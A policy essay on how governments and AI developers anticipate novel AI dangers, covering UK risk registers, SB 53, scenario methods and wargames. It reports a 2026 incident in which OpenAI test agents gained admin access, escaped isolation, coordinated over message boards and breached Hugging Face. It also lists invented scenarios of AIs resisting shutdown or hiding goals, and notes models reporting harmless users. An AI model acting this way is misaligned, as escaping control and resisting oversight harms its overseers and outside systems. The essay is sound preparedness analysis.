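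In early July the agents' activity knocked out the internal service they were using. Security staff found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it, took it offline, repaired it and let the tests resume on 7 July. The next day agents set up a new message board. In Dewar's terms, OpenAI had taken a shaping action but had not hedged, because it restored the isolation and continued as if it would now hold. OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests.

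The staff responsible for responding did not understand what the messages meant. Some of their colleagues had seen the message board in May, so part of the problem was a failure to pass information on. Expectations may also have contributed, because staff who run a hacking test expect to see hacking, and an alert about it can look like proof that the test is working. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, though it is hard to judge how clear they were without knowing how many other alerts the staff handled in those weeks.

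Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI. The METR and Redwood researchers did not examine the events in May, the company's response or its planned repairs. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and said these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI's admission that it missed early signs is believable because it reflects badly on the company. Its claim that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in deserves more caution, because it refers to the monitoring system OpenAI had in August, after the investigators had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at catching such behaviour.

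Afterwards OpenAI paused one kind of training on models that it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in all tests and trial-and-error training where the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After a severe alert, the staff on call should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when the test kept running because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI is also building more isolated sandboxes, with controls meant to prevent a single breach from opening a route to the internet.

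The same assumption failed elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta each disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Misconfiguration is a much more ordinary failure than an unknown flaw, and a checklist might have caught it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had also documented dozens of incidents of AI agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst, preferably with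 outside researchers. With a log, OpenAI's staff could also have compared the June alert with earlier incidents.

### DeepSeek, and what counts as a strategic surprise

Governments can hold a fixed assumption about AI after specialists have given it up. American policymakers had assumed that China could not produce advanced, competitive AI at scale, so they were shocked when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Langan Riekhof and Lin note in a paper for the Hoover Institution (May 2026) that most AI researchers were not. Chinese teams had been openly publishing papers and filing patents, but officials didn't talk to researchers often enough to know what was in them.

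The first assumption rested on a second, that better AI required better chips. American export controls limited China's access to the most advanced chips, which would hold China back only if this second assumption were true. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that made fuller use of the chips they had. Programmers had known this approach for decades but had largely dropped it when computing power became cheap. A planner who asked what would have to be true for the export controls to work could have found the assumption without secret information.

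Langan Riekhof and Lin define strategic technological surprises as technological developments that "significantly and unexpectedly invalidate core planning assumptions", change a strategic domain and so require a major response. This is close to Dewar's idea of a load-bearing assumption that fails, except that their definition includes the response. They accept that the label therefore depends partly on policymakers' discretion. Under this definition, a government that ignores an overturned assumption has not had a strategic surprise. The definition is therefore better for classifying past cases than for deciding which new developments deserve attention.

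### Do such checks improve judgement?

Several quicker techniques do part of what Dewar's method does. In a key-assumptions check, which intelligence analysts use, a group lists the assumptions behind its conclusion and asks why each must be true and when it might not be. This resembles the first two steps of Dewar's method, without the signposts or the actions. In a premortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, team members imagine that their plan has already failed and each write down why. Starting from the failure may lead them to an assumption that nobody had listed. A red team plays the opponent and tries to defeat the plan.

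Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend all of these, but they also explain that red teams go wrong because people who don't know an opponent well play it as they would act themselves. This is a particular problem with AI. A human red team attacking a sandbox will probably behave like a few skilled people with a deadline, not like 1,200 agents that pass each other discoveries for days and sometimes give up their own exercises to help the rest.

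Experiments give the techniques some support. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of business students work on the same case. Groups told to criticise a proposal or argue for a rival one produced better recommendations and brought out better assumptions than groups that sought consensus, but the consensus groups were more satisfied. Dewar and colleagues argued that nothing done in the short term could prove a planning method, and that the general test was whether planners found it useful. The students' satisfaction suggests that this test could mislead, since planners may find a pleasant method useful even when it doesn't help.

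The evidence for premortems is narrower than their popularity suggests. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than other ways of criticising it did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Advocates often claim that imagining a failure as certain makes people 30 per cent better at identifying its causes. They cite *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), which measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, but not whether the reasons were correct.

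Formal procedures can also fail to help trained analysts. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel tested a technique in which analysts score each piece of evidence against several explanations. They found mixed evidence that it reduced bias, and signs that it might make judgements less consistent. Appointing a critic is not enough either. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than one playing devil's advocate. This weakens the case for Langan Riekhof and Lin's proposal to place an official devil's advocate beside policymakers.

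These studies used short exercises, mostly with students, and none followed a real plan for years. They justify spending an afternoon on a premortem, but they don't show that a premortem makes a plan more trustworthy. At OpenAI in June, the obstacle was different, because staff had already seen the assumption fail.

### How far a scenario may depart from the present

Each of these techniques depends on someone deciding which failures are plausible enough to consider. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) advised officials who commission AI scenarios on how to make this decision. They recommended a "minimal rewrite of the future", which changes as little as possible about where technology is already heading, and scenarios that stay within what existing governments and organisations could do.

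Without such a rule, officials can focus on a few exotic dangers and neglect a larger number of ordinary ones. Montgomery and Nelson cite an estimate that 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was very unlikely. Preparing for such an attack kept weapons on high alert, which made an accidental launch more likely. Officials also learn little from a scenario that needs five breakthroughs about what to do if only one occurs. They can still study loss of control under the rule. Montgomery and Nelson dismissed the story of an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips, but thought an AI that deliberately seized power was a more likely danger.

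Montgomery and Nelson's examples of excessive rewriting included scenarios that relied on machine-learning methods or datasets that did not yet exist. Taken literally in November 2020, this rule would have excluded much of what happened at OpenAI in 2026. Language models could already write fluent text, but nobody had trained one to reason in writing for hours, operate a computer and find unknown flaws in software. A planner who described hundreds of such agents cooperating on an attack would have been making what Montgomery and Nelson called "heroic assumptions". They did ask for scenarios creative enough to alert the reader to something new, but they gave no way to decide when creativity should override the rule. Since forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, a rule that favours the current path is likely to underestimate it too.

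DeepSeek would have passed easily because its engineers revived a known method under known constraints. Officials still missed it, which shows that even a modest scenario can go unexamined.

Dewar and colleagues used a looser rule than Montgomery and Nelson, allowing any change that was plausible within the planning period. Longer plans could therefore consider larger departures from the present. They warned planners to think carefully about how quickly change *can* occur, rather than how quickly it will, because technologists in particular tend to underestimate this. A laboratory deciding in June 2026 whether to run another hacking test that month could have found the danger while following Montgomery and Nelson's rule, since its agents had already reached the internet and begun to exchange messages. A government writing a six-year plan in 2020 would have had to break Montgomery and Nelson's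 rule to find it.

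## How official risk lists include or leave out AI dangers

Governments keep official lists of dangers, known as risk registers, and usually rank the entries by likelihood and impact. An entry gives a department the job of planning for that danger and grounds to ask for money. Britain's full list is the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The latest public version, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July and has 95 entries, including floods, pandemics and attacks on satellites.

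### From proposal to plan

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published internal pages that explain how a danger gets onto the NSRA. They are undated, but they match the 2019 method described in the Royal Academy of Engineering's 2023 review, *Building resilience*.

Under these rules, any department could propose a new danger by making a case from original sources. To propose the self-copying AI system in the earlier example, officials could cite the 2026 laboratory tests. A cross-government steering group then asked whether the danger had consequences that no other entry covered, or was much more likely than entries with similar consequences.

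The danger also had to be a credible possibility within the next two years. In general this meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For an attack, it was enough to show that someone had the intent and the capability and that Britain was vulnerable. (The pages also give the floor as 0.00001 per cent, which is a slip, because 1 in 100,000 is 0.001 per cent.)

Rejected proposals went onto a secondary list of "risks under review". Two of the permitted reasons for rejection could easily apply to the self-copying system. One is that its impact resembles that of a more likely danger, since the disruption to hospitals and banks might look like an ordinary cyber attack. A hospital could use much the same plan for working without computers in either case, but a plan for cyber attacks might never settle who can order a cloud company to delete a rogue system. The other is that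 there is too little evidence to assess the danger.

If a danger passes screening, the department responsible for it writes a reasonable worst case. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, it is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Hydrologists can use flood records to judge whether that is too extreme. The department responsible for the AI entry would have no such record to guide its assumptions about how many copies of the AI there are, how long they survive and what they disrupt, yet those assumptions would largely determine the score.

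Officials score the impact of the worst case on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. They also put its likelihood into one of five bands, from below 0.2 per cent to above 25 per cent, and outside experts review the results. In the 2020 register, the indicative figures for the top impact level began at just over 1,000 deaths in the UK or £10 billion in economic damage, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people could get the same score as one that killed two million.

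Officials plot each danger on a matrix by its likelihood and impact scores. Dangers in the red area are likely to need specific plans. For most others, officials plan for consequences that many dangers share, such as power cuts. If a danger has a significant impact but a low likelihood, they can decide case by case whether it needs a specific plan. A novel danger with a low likelihood score may therefore never get its own plan.

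### The two-year horizon and the 1-in-100,000 floor

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) state that the NSRA excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000. They cite David Blagden's 2018 critique of the British approach and a 2021 House of Lords report. This was true of the 2019 method, but the two-year horizon has since changed.

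The UK government has changed how far ahead it assesses national risks several times. The original National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) covered the next 20 years, according to the government's *Fact Sheet 2*. The 2015 *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, which drew on a separate assessment, covered five years, and the 2019 NSRA covered two. In 2023 officials went back to five years for accidents and natural hazards but kept two for malicious acts, according to Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*. The 2026 guide keeps both periods, on the grounds that malicious threats change much more quickly.

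The 2026 guide doesn't mention a floor in its account of the scoring, and its lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2 per cent. Officials may still apply a floor in the classified guidance, so the public guide doesn't show whether they have abolished it.

The floor of 1 in 100,000 a year probably excluded less than critics suggest. An adviser who gave the self-copying system a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would have put it at a hundred times the floor. But the rule required evidence of such a chance, and a danger that has never occurred has no record to provide it, so lowering the floor to 1 in a million would not have solved the problem.

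The time horizon for assessing risks matters more for AI than for other risks. Under the two-year rule, officials could leave out a system that developers might build in three years, even if preparing for it would take four. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that a short period may not leave enough time to set up strategic protections. The five-year horizon is better, but it applies only to accidents.

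The different periods also affect the scores. Suppose officials estimate a 0.4 per cent chance each year that an AI system copies itself across the internet and causes a crisis. If the system escapes by accident, they use the five-year chance, which is about 2 per cent and falls in the middle likelihood band. If a criminal releases it, they use the two-year chance, which is about 0.8 per cent and falls in the band below. It is unclear which period applies if nobody meant the system to escape but the system itself works to avoid removal.

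### AI as a chronic risk

The UK government now separates acute risks, which are sudden events such as fires and terrorist attacks, from chronic risks, which gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life. The public register has concentrated on acute risks since 2023. In July 2025 the government published its first separate assessment of chronic risks, the *Chronic risks analysis*, which covers 26 of them. The 2026 guide lists the "evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

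Many effects of AI belong among chronic risks. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report issued with the 2026 register, discusses AI under longer-term challenges and mentions jobs, social trust and deepfakes. But the chronic label describes the technology as a whole, and an AI system that spread to thousands of computers over a weekend would be a sudden emergency.

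The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended separating chronic risks from acute ones because officials found it hard to write a worst case for a danger that builds up slowly. It asked for a "separate but linked process", and the government does link the two. Whenever it updates the register, the owners of acute risks must show how chronic risks, including AI, affect theirs. For instance, the department responsible for the risk of cyber attacks has to consider that AI can speed up attacks and reduce the skill needed to launch them.

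This works when AI makes a listed danger worse, but an acute danger with no entry has no owner to do the work. The new entries in 2026 also suggest that officials learn mainly from past events. They added "digital resilience failure" after a global IT outage in July 2024, and an entry for a cyber attack on water infrastructure after reported attacks on that sector.

The British register can include a danger whose cause is unknown, provided officials can describe its consequences. In its pandemic entry, officials now plan for "disease X", a pandemic caused by an unidentified pathogen. They give it a 5 to 25 per cent likelihood and assume that up to half the population falls ill. The worst case used to be based on influenza, but it now allows for all five routes of transmission. This entry is a good reason to doubt the stronger claim by Mengesha and colleagues that the British method excludes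 hard-to-anticipate AI scenarios "by definition".

Officials could write an entry like the one for pandemics for an AI system that nobody can readily shut down, without specifying which company built it or how it escaped. Its likelihood would be much harder to estimate than a pandemic's, because past pandemics give some idea of how often new ones arrive. The entry would need to record that the likelihood is unknown, and the published matrix has no place for that.

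### Criticism and reform

The House of Lords committee that examined the UK's risk management system in 2021 thought its faults went well beyond AI. UK Parliament's summary, *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, described the system as deficient and too inflexible, centralised and opaque. The committee's report, the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, defined extreme risks by how widespread their damage would be, set no minimum likelihood, and included slow changes as well as sudden shocks. One member had joined the committee hoping to examine dangers from new technologies such as AI. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), they complained that officials had rarely thought more than two years ahead and that the system was biased against unlikely but high-impact dangers.

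Other critics also saw likelihood as the main difficulty. Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, told the committee that Britain was probably poorly prepared for dangers whose likelihood is hard to estimate. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which the Cabinet Office had asked to review the method, found that confidence in the likelihood scores varied and was lowest for malicious threats and for events that had never occurred. It recommended that the government stop using likelihood as the main way of setting priorities, develop several scenarios for each risk, and build up the capacity to identify emerging risks.

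The Academy's most radical proposal was a matrix that compares impact with preparedness. Officials would no longer have to put a probability on the self-copying system. They would assess how much harm it could do and how ready the country was, and they could gauge readiness now by checking who has the power to shut the system down. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made a more modest proposal to assess the country's vulnerability to each acute risk alongside the risk's likelihood.

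The committee wanted to move from forecasting separate dangers towards general preparedness, according to PreventionWeb's summary, *Preparing for extreme risks*. Ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the report in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). Officials have since lengthened the time horizon for hazards, and in 2025 they began to update the register as evidence arrives, according to BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025). They are now reviewing the NSRA's method again, partly to consider several scenarios for each risk, and expect to apply the results from 2027. Likelihood is still one of the NSRA's two axes. Another Lords committee is examining national resilience and is due to report by 30 November 2026, according to the Hazards Forum (2026).

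### A longer American horizon

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess threats to human civilisation over the next 30 years, including very unlikely ones. It listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and threats from emerging technologies. RAND carried out the assessment and examined AI as an emerging technology in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024).

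RAND's researchers thought AI could worsen other catastrophes, such as nuclear war and pandemics, much as British officials treat it as a driver of listed risks. But they also considered whether AI could disempower people, and they did not have to show that this might happen within two or five years. The American law therefore made it easier to include a novel danger. Its open heading let RAND include AI although Congress had not named it, and the duty to list even very unlikely threats required some search beyond the familiar ones. However, an assessment of "AI" gives an emergency planner much less to work with than a worst case for a particular failure.

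### The lists that developers use

Rules for AI companies also depend on lists. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 is a law that has applied since January 2026. Companies also publish their own frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This section compares its April 2025 edition.

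| List | AI dangers named | Harm required | Duty to look for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Large-scale harm, with no fixed figure | Yes |
| SB 53 | Expert-level help with the same kinds of weapons; cyber attacks or certain serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading its developer's or user's control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | No |
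| OpenAI's framework | Biological and chemical capability; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No outside duty, but OpenAI keeps a second list for research |

The EU code comes closest to requiring companies to look for risks beyond those it names. A company that signs it must assess the four named risks and draw up a wider list of risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must then decide which of these are systemic, using evidence such as information about similar models and past incidents. A regulator could ask a company to show that it had done this, but would find it much harder to prove that the company should have thought of a danger that nobody else had thought of.

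SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, but the law defines that term with a closed list. The self-copying system would count because it evades its developer's control, but only if a single incident caused enough harm. If its copies caused $20 million in property damage in each of 60 separate incidents, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no single incident would reach the law's $1 billion threshold. The definition also covers only foreseeable risks, so it gives developers no duty to look for others. California's Department of Technology must review some of the law's definitions every year, such as which models and developers it covers, but it need not review the definition of catastrophic risk.

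OpenAI recognises some dangers but leaves them off the main list in its framework. To be tracked on that list, a danger must be plausible, severe, measurable and new compared with what people could already do, and its harm must be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI placed autonomous replication in a secondary group of "research categories" that did not yet meet these criteria. Requiring dangers to be measurable is reasonable if test results are to trigger safeguards, but it favours dangers for which someone has already built a test. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, by contrast, covers harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control, as well as weapons, cyber attacks and AI research.

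A company may imagine a danger too narrowly even when its category is on the list. OpenAI was already tracking cybersecurity before the Hugging Face break-in, but had not planned for agents that cooperated.

### The case for a short list

A short list has advantages. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) explains that regulators adopted risk categories partly because they have too little time and money to examine everything. A company can build a test for a named danger, and a regulator can check whether the company ran it. A finance ministry can fund a fixed number of plans. An order to prevent every possible AI catastrophe would be far harder to enforce, and a company could comply by writing a long document full of vague possibilities.

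Long lists also take a lot of work to use. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to judge 65 government capabilities against 28 AI scenarios, which would take 1,820 ratings even with one rater per combination. Their small team assessed only 13 of the capabilities. To limit this work, the NSRA uses scenarios that represent many others, so the same plan for a prolonged power cut can be used whether a storm, a faulty cable or an AI system causes it.

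Fry objects that nobody can calculate the probability or impact of the harms from some AI technologies, so sorting these technologies by risk gives a false impression of knowledge. This is a reason not to rely on the ranking, but it doesn't show that a longer list would be better. A short list is most dangerous when all its entries come from the same kind of recent experience. In the mid-2000s, American emergency planners adopted 15 scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues complain that this set continued to shape planning long after the threats had changed.

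It would be better to keep a short list for enforcement and funding, and a second list of dangers that have not yet qualified for it. The NSRA's "risks under review" and OpenAI's research categories already partly serve as second lists, but the internal NSRA pages only earmark rejected risks for "future review", without a deadline. Someone should be assigned to look for evidence on each rejected risk and report by a set date. Otherwise, a danger that officials reject for lack of evidence will stay off the main list until it causes harm.

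## How researchers search for dangers nobody has described

A second list helps only with dangers that somebody has already proposed, so some researchers deliberately try to think of new ones. They use four methods, each of which misses different dangers.

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining dimensions | A few features on which dangers can differ | Write a scenario for every combination | A spread of short scenarios | Features that nobody chose |
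| Detailed narrative | A type of catastrophe and knowledge of the setting | Write the events in order, then have other people estimate likelihood and loss | A chain of events with a price attached | Slow harms, and whatever the writers cannot imagine |
| Role-play and wargames | Players, roles, goals and rules | Players make moves and respond to each other | Patterns of rivalry, alliance and deceit | Parties that nobody plays |
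| Open-ended testing | A working AI model, tools and a loose task | Let the model act, then read what it did | Behaviour that has really occurred | Future models, and behaviour that readers do not recognise |

### Filling every combination

Mengesha and colleagues wanted scenarios that differed from each other as much as possible, whether or not they were likely. They took four kinds of AI crisis and chose three dimensions for each, with two possible values per dimension, which gives eight combinations for each kind of crisis. For loss of control, they asked whether the AI is concentrated in a few hands or diffuse, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves in a repeating cycle. The scenarios in this table are simple inventions that fit those dimensions.

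| Where the AI is | Harm | Self-improvement | Invented scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Tangible | No | A model that runs a national power grid ignores an order to stop |
| Concentrated | Tangible | Yes | A model that designed its own successor takes over its developer's data centres and damages them |
| Concentrated | Intangible | No | A model that advises most ministries slants its advice to stay in use |
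| Concentrated | Intangible | Yes | A developer's staff approve each new model without understanding what it is for |
| Diffuse | Tangible | No | Copies on thousands of rented computers disrupt hospitals |
| Diffuse | Tangible | Yes | The copies improve after each attempt to remove them, and the damage grows |
| Diffuse | Intangible | No | Millions of household assistants discourage their owners from switching them off |
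| Diffuse | Intangible | Yes | Assistants in many firms retrain each other until managers no longer make the decisions |

A team that started from the self-copying system would probably write only the scenario about hospitals. Using the grid, they would also consider the one about household assistants, in which nothing escapes and nobody is injured. When several scenarios fitted one combination, Mengesha and colleagues preferred the more severe ones. Four kinds of crisis should have produced at least 32 scenarios, but their library has 28 or 29, depending on the count, so at least three combinations stayed empty.

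Without a grid, planners can favor one kind of danger without deciding to. Of the 15 American planning scenarios, 12 are about terrorism. If planners score each piece of equipment by how many scenarios call for it, something useful only against terrorists can score up to 12, while something useful only in the other scenarios can score at most three. This method treats terrorism as four times as important as everything else, though nobody has said that it is.

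A grid does not remove this kind of bias, but it lets outsiders see where the bias came from. Mengesha and colleagues concede that a different team would have drawn a different space. Chin (2025) drew a different one in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. His seven dimensions include whether someone intends the harm, whether the AI causes it by succeeding or by failing, and whether one agent or several are involved. The dimensions' values allow 192 combinations. Chin used the dimensions to describe six dangers. He chose most of these because people already discuss or test for them, so he was classifying dangers more than searching for new ones.

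Chin's dimensions could still help in a search. He describes the danger from biological and chemical weapons as one AI helping a person along a direct path to harm. Changing "one" to "several" suggests a different case, in which a person divides the work among several AI services and each piece looks harmless.

Mengesha and colleagues did not include the number of interacting agents among their dimensions. A planner using their grid would not have had to consider 1,200 agents sharing discoveries, as OpenAI's did during the attack on Hugging Face. Chin's dimensions would have raised the possibility, but they leave out self-improvement. Including every dimension soon becomes unmanageable, because each two-valued dimension doubles the number of scenarios, and ten of them give 1,024.

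### What a government's set contains

Governments need a set small enough for busy officials to use. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June for British policymakers, has five scenarios built from six uncertainties:

- how capable AI becomes
- how widely companies, countries and the public have access to the best models
- how secure and controllable the systems are
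- how much people use them
- how many workers they displace
- how far countries cooperate

Each uncertainty has a scale from 1 to 5. Six such scales allow 15,625 combinations, so the five published scenarios are a tiny selection.

Progress slows in two of the scenarios. In "Slow Burn", AI still writes nearly all code by 2030, but people limit its independence and defences mostly keep up with attackers. In "Open Frontier", AI is no more capable than in "Slow Burn", but models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best private ones, and attackers outpace defenders. Comparing the two shows that danger can grow without further gains in capability.

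Two other scenarios assume continued progress. Workers mostly adapt in "Augmented Growth", but AI displaces a large share of office workers in "Transformation Economy". In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while rival countries neglect safety. The AI has concealed goals it picked up in training and has gained significant control over critical systems.

The scenarios are not assigned likelihoods. They assume that the UK government does not intervene, so officials can test a policy by adding it to each one. They describe the general state of the world more than particular accidents, and the Government Office for Science expects departments to write their own, more specific stories about what each scenario would mean for, say, hospitals or the police.

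The office's 2023 exercise shows how a wide search can narrow. More than 70 experts contributed. Five uncertainties, each with two extremes, gave 32 combinations. The office removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. Voting is a sensible way to produce a usable set, but it is likely to remove combinations that look strange. Schelling warned, in writing about Pearl Harbor, that planners mistake the strange for the improbable.

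The new edition uses the same general method and has a similar weakness. It mostly assumes that more capable AI will also be more widely used, although the office concedes that this could turn out to be wrong. The assumption doesn't cover a highly capable system with hardly any users, such as the unreleased research model in the Hugging Face attack.

### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues want scenario writers to supply enough detail for an insurer to estimate its losses. Their model is American terrorism insurance, where a federal programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one exercise, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning and scatters radioactive caesium, which a south-westerly wind carries about 10 kilometres across named districts. An insurer can look up its customers in that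 area and add up the likely claims for damaged buildings, lost business and workers' medical care, which it could not do if the scenario were only "a terrorist attack on a large city".

In the Atlanta exercise, the insurers mainly estimate the loss, so they get little practice at estimating how often such an event happens. In dark speculation, they would have to estimate both, and the frequency is usually harder.

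The procedure runs in a loop of six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, a charity or an insurance firm, writes a detailed account of one catastrophe. It sets out the events, who or what causes each one, and the circumstances.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often the catastrophe would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real incidents and update their estimates for those.
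4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events.
5. It publishes the account and the new figures.
6. It writes another account and sends it to the underwriters.

A useful catastrophe scenario has at least one turning point, where a different action by a person or a machine would have prevented the loss. In a scenario where an AI system copies itself, the turning point might come when a cloud company accepts payment from an account that no human controls. Planners can then look for a way to intervene there.

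Carpenter and colleagues treat the total harm from AI as the sum of a steady trend, small random variations and sudden large losses. Dark speculation deals only with the sudden losses, so its results would not include a gradual decline in public trust, however serious it became.

They calculate the expected cost of these losses as the flood agency did, from frequency and average size. Suppose real AI incidents cost a country £40 million a year. The underwriters also price three imagined disasters:

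- a 1-in-50 yearly chance of losing £1 billion, which adds £20 million a year
- a 1-in-200 chance of losing £10 billion, which adds £50 million
- a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing £30 billion, which adds £30 million

The combined estimate is £140 million a year. An analyst who counts only observed events gets £40 million. The model is more generous to her and assumes that she notices some fraction π of the imagined danger anyway. Her estimate then falls short of the combined one by

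(1 − π) × (frequency × average loss), added up over the imagined disasters.

If π is 0.2, she misses £80 million of the £100 million and arrives at £60 million.

Carpenter and colleagues prove that her shortfall has this form, and that she also underestimates how much losses could vary. If she gets better at imagining disasters by herself, speculation helps most in the early rounds. They also prove that there is a best round to stop.

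These are theorems about a model, and they compare the analyst with the underwriters, whose figures could be wrong. If the three imagined disasters really add only £10 million a year, the true total is £50 million, and the analyst's £60 million is far closer to it than the underwriters' £140 million. The model allows underwriters to misjudge the size of a loss but assumes that their errors cancel out on average, which is a lot to assume about events nobody has seen. Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of the procedure and suggest that the best way to find out whether it is worthless is to try it.

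Some researchers separate the writers who imagine disasters from the underwriters who estimate how often they would happen. A writer's job is to make a disaster convincing, and a detailed story can seem more likely than it is. An underwriter who didn't help write it is freer to put its frequency close to zero. Otherwise, one frightening story could raise the estimated loss enough for a regulator to ban a technology. The benefit depends on the underwriters being calmer than the writers, which the model assumes. If the underwriters share the writers' fears, an analyst who never heard the story may be the one to avoid a false alarm.

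Keeping the two groups completely separate would also prevent useful feedback. Carpenter and colleagues want the groups to inform and refine each other's work over time, but they treat them as independent in their mathematics. If an underwriter points out that a story leaves out how the attackers got paid, the writers may improve the next one, but they may also learn what persuades underwriters.

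Carpenter and colleagues warn that publishing the stories also carries risks, because criminals might learn from them and an AI system working against its overseers might choose a harm that nobody had written about. They suggest keeping some speculation private, although step 5 requires the agency to publish.

### Letting other people choose the moves

In a wargame, players make their own decisions and have to respond to each other's, whereas a writer controls every character in a story. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) looked back on 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. They designed the game partly to explore possible futures and partly to teach people about catastrophic risks from AI.

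Two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. On each turn, a team divides its research effort among the available technologies and takes up to two policy actions, which can be anything it can describe. It may keep some of its moves secret. All teams commit to their moves before learning what the others have done, and a facilitator then decides what happens. At the end, a dice roll usually helps determine whether the most advanced AI is safe.

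Some events recurred because of how the game was designed. Teams often hacked each other, but the game gives every team a stock of "cyber power" to spend. Companies usually moved faster than governments could regulate them because the designers had set up the game to work that way unless governments acted early.

Other patterns came more from the players. Several teams often developed the most advanced AI on the same final turn, so there was no single winner to regulate or attack. In some races, the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Teams signed agreements to limit research and continued it in secret. Governments sometimes took strong action on safety early in the game and then turned to other goals. A risk register would probably omit this last danger because it isn't a single event. The facilitators came away more worried about war between states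 over AI.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is weak. The three facilitators helped create the game, judged the players' actions and wrote about the results. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the account depends on memory. Most players knew more about AI than the general public, and all five conference games were played among effective altruists, many of whom work on AI risk. Players from other backgrounds, such as energy ministers, might have formed different alliances. The games can suggest that a sequence of moves is possible, but the share of games in which it appears is not an estimate of its probability in the real world.

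The designers also kept the standard game to teams that can either build advanced AI or govern its developers directly. They tried adding other teams in early versions, but those had few moves and rarely changed the outcome. Leaving them out keeps the game playable, but it means players won't discover what a frightened cloud company might do. No one plays the AI either. Its behaviour depends largely on the facilitator and the dice, so the game can reveal how people might compete over a dangerous system but not how the system would act.

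### Letting a model act

Researchers have to test real models to find dangers nobody has described. In an ordinary test, they choose beforehand which behaviour to measure. In an open-ended test, they give the model a role, some tools and a loose goal, then search the record of what it did for anything unexpected.

Anthropic automated part of this work in 2025 with a tool called Petri, in which one AI agent simulates the users and the environment while another grades the model's conduct. Its researchers ran 14 models through 111 starting situations. Some models tried to report their supposed employers for wrongdoing. On closer study, the researchers found that models sometimes did so even when the conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Someone designing a test of whether a model will report fraud might not think to include harmless conduct.

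People still wrote the starting situations and decided what the grader should look for. Carpenter and colleagues likewise say that red-teaming in general is limited by the prompts, settings and hazards evaluators think of, and that a model may also conceal what it can do.

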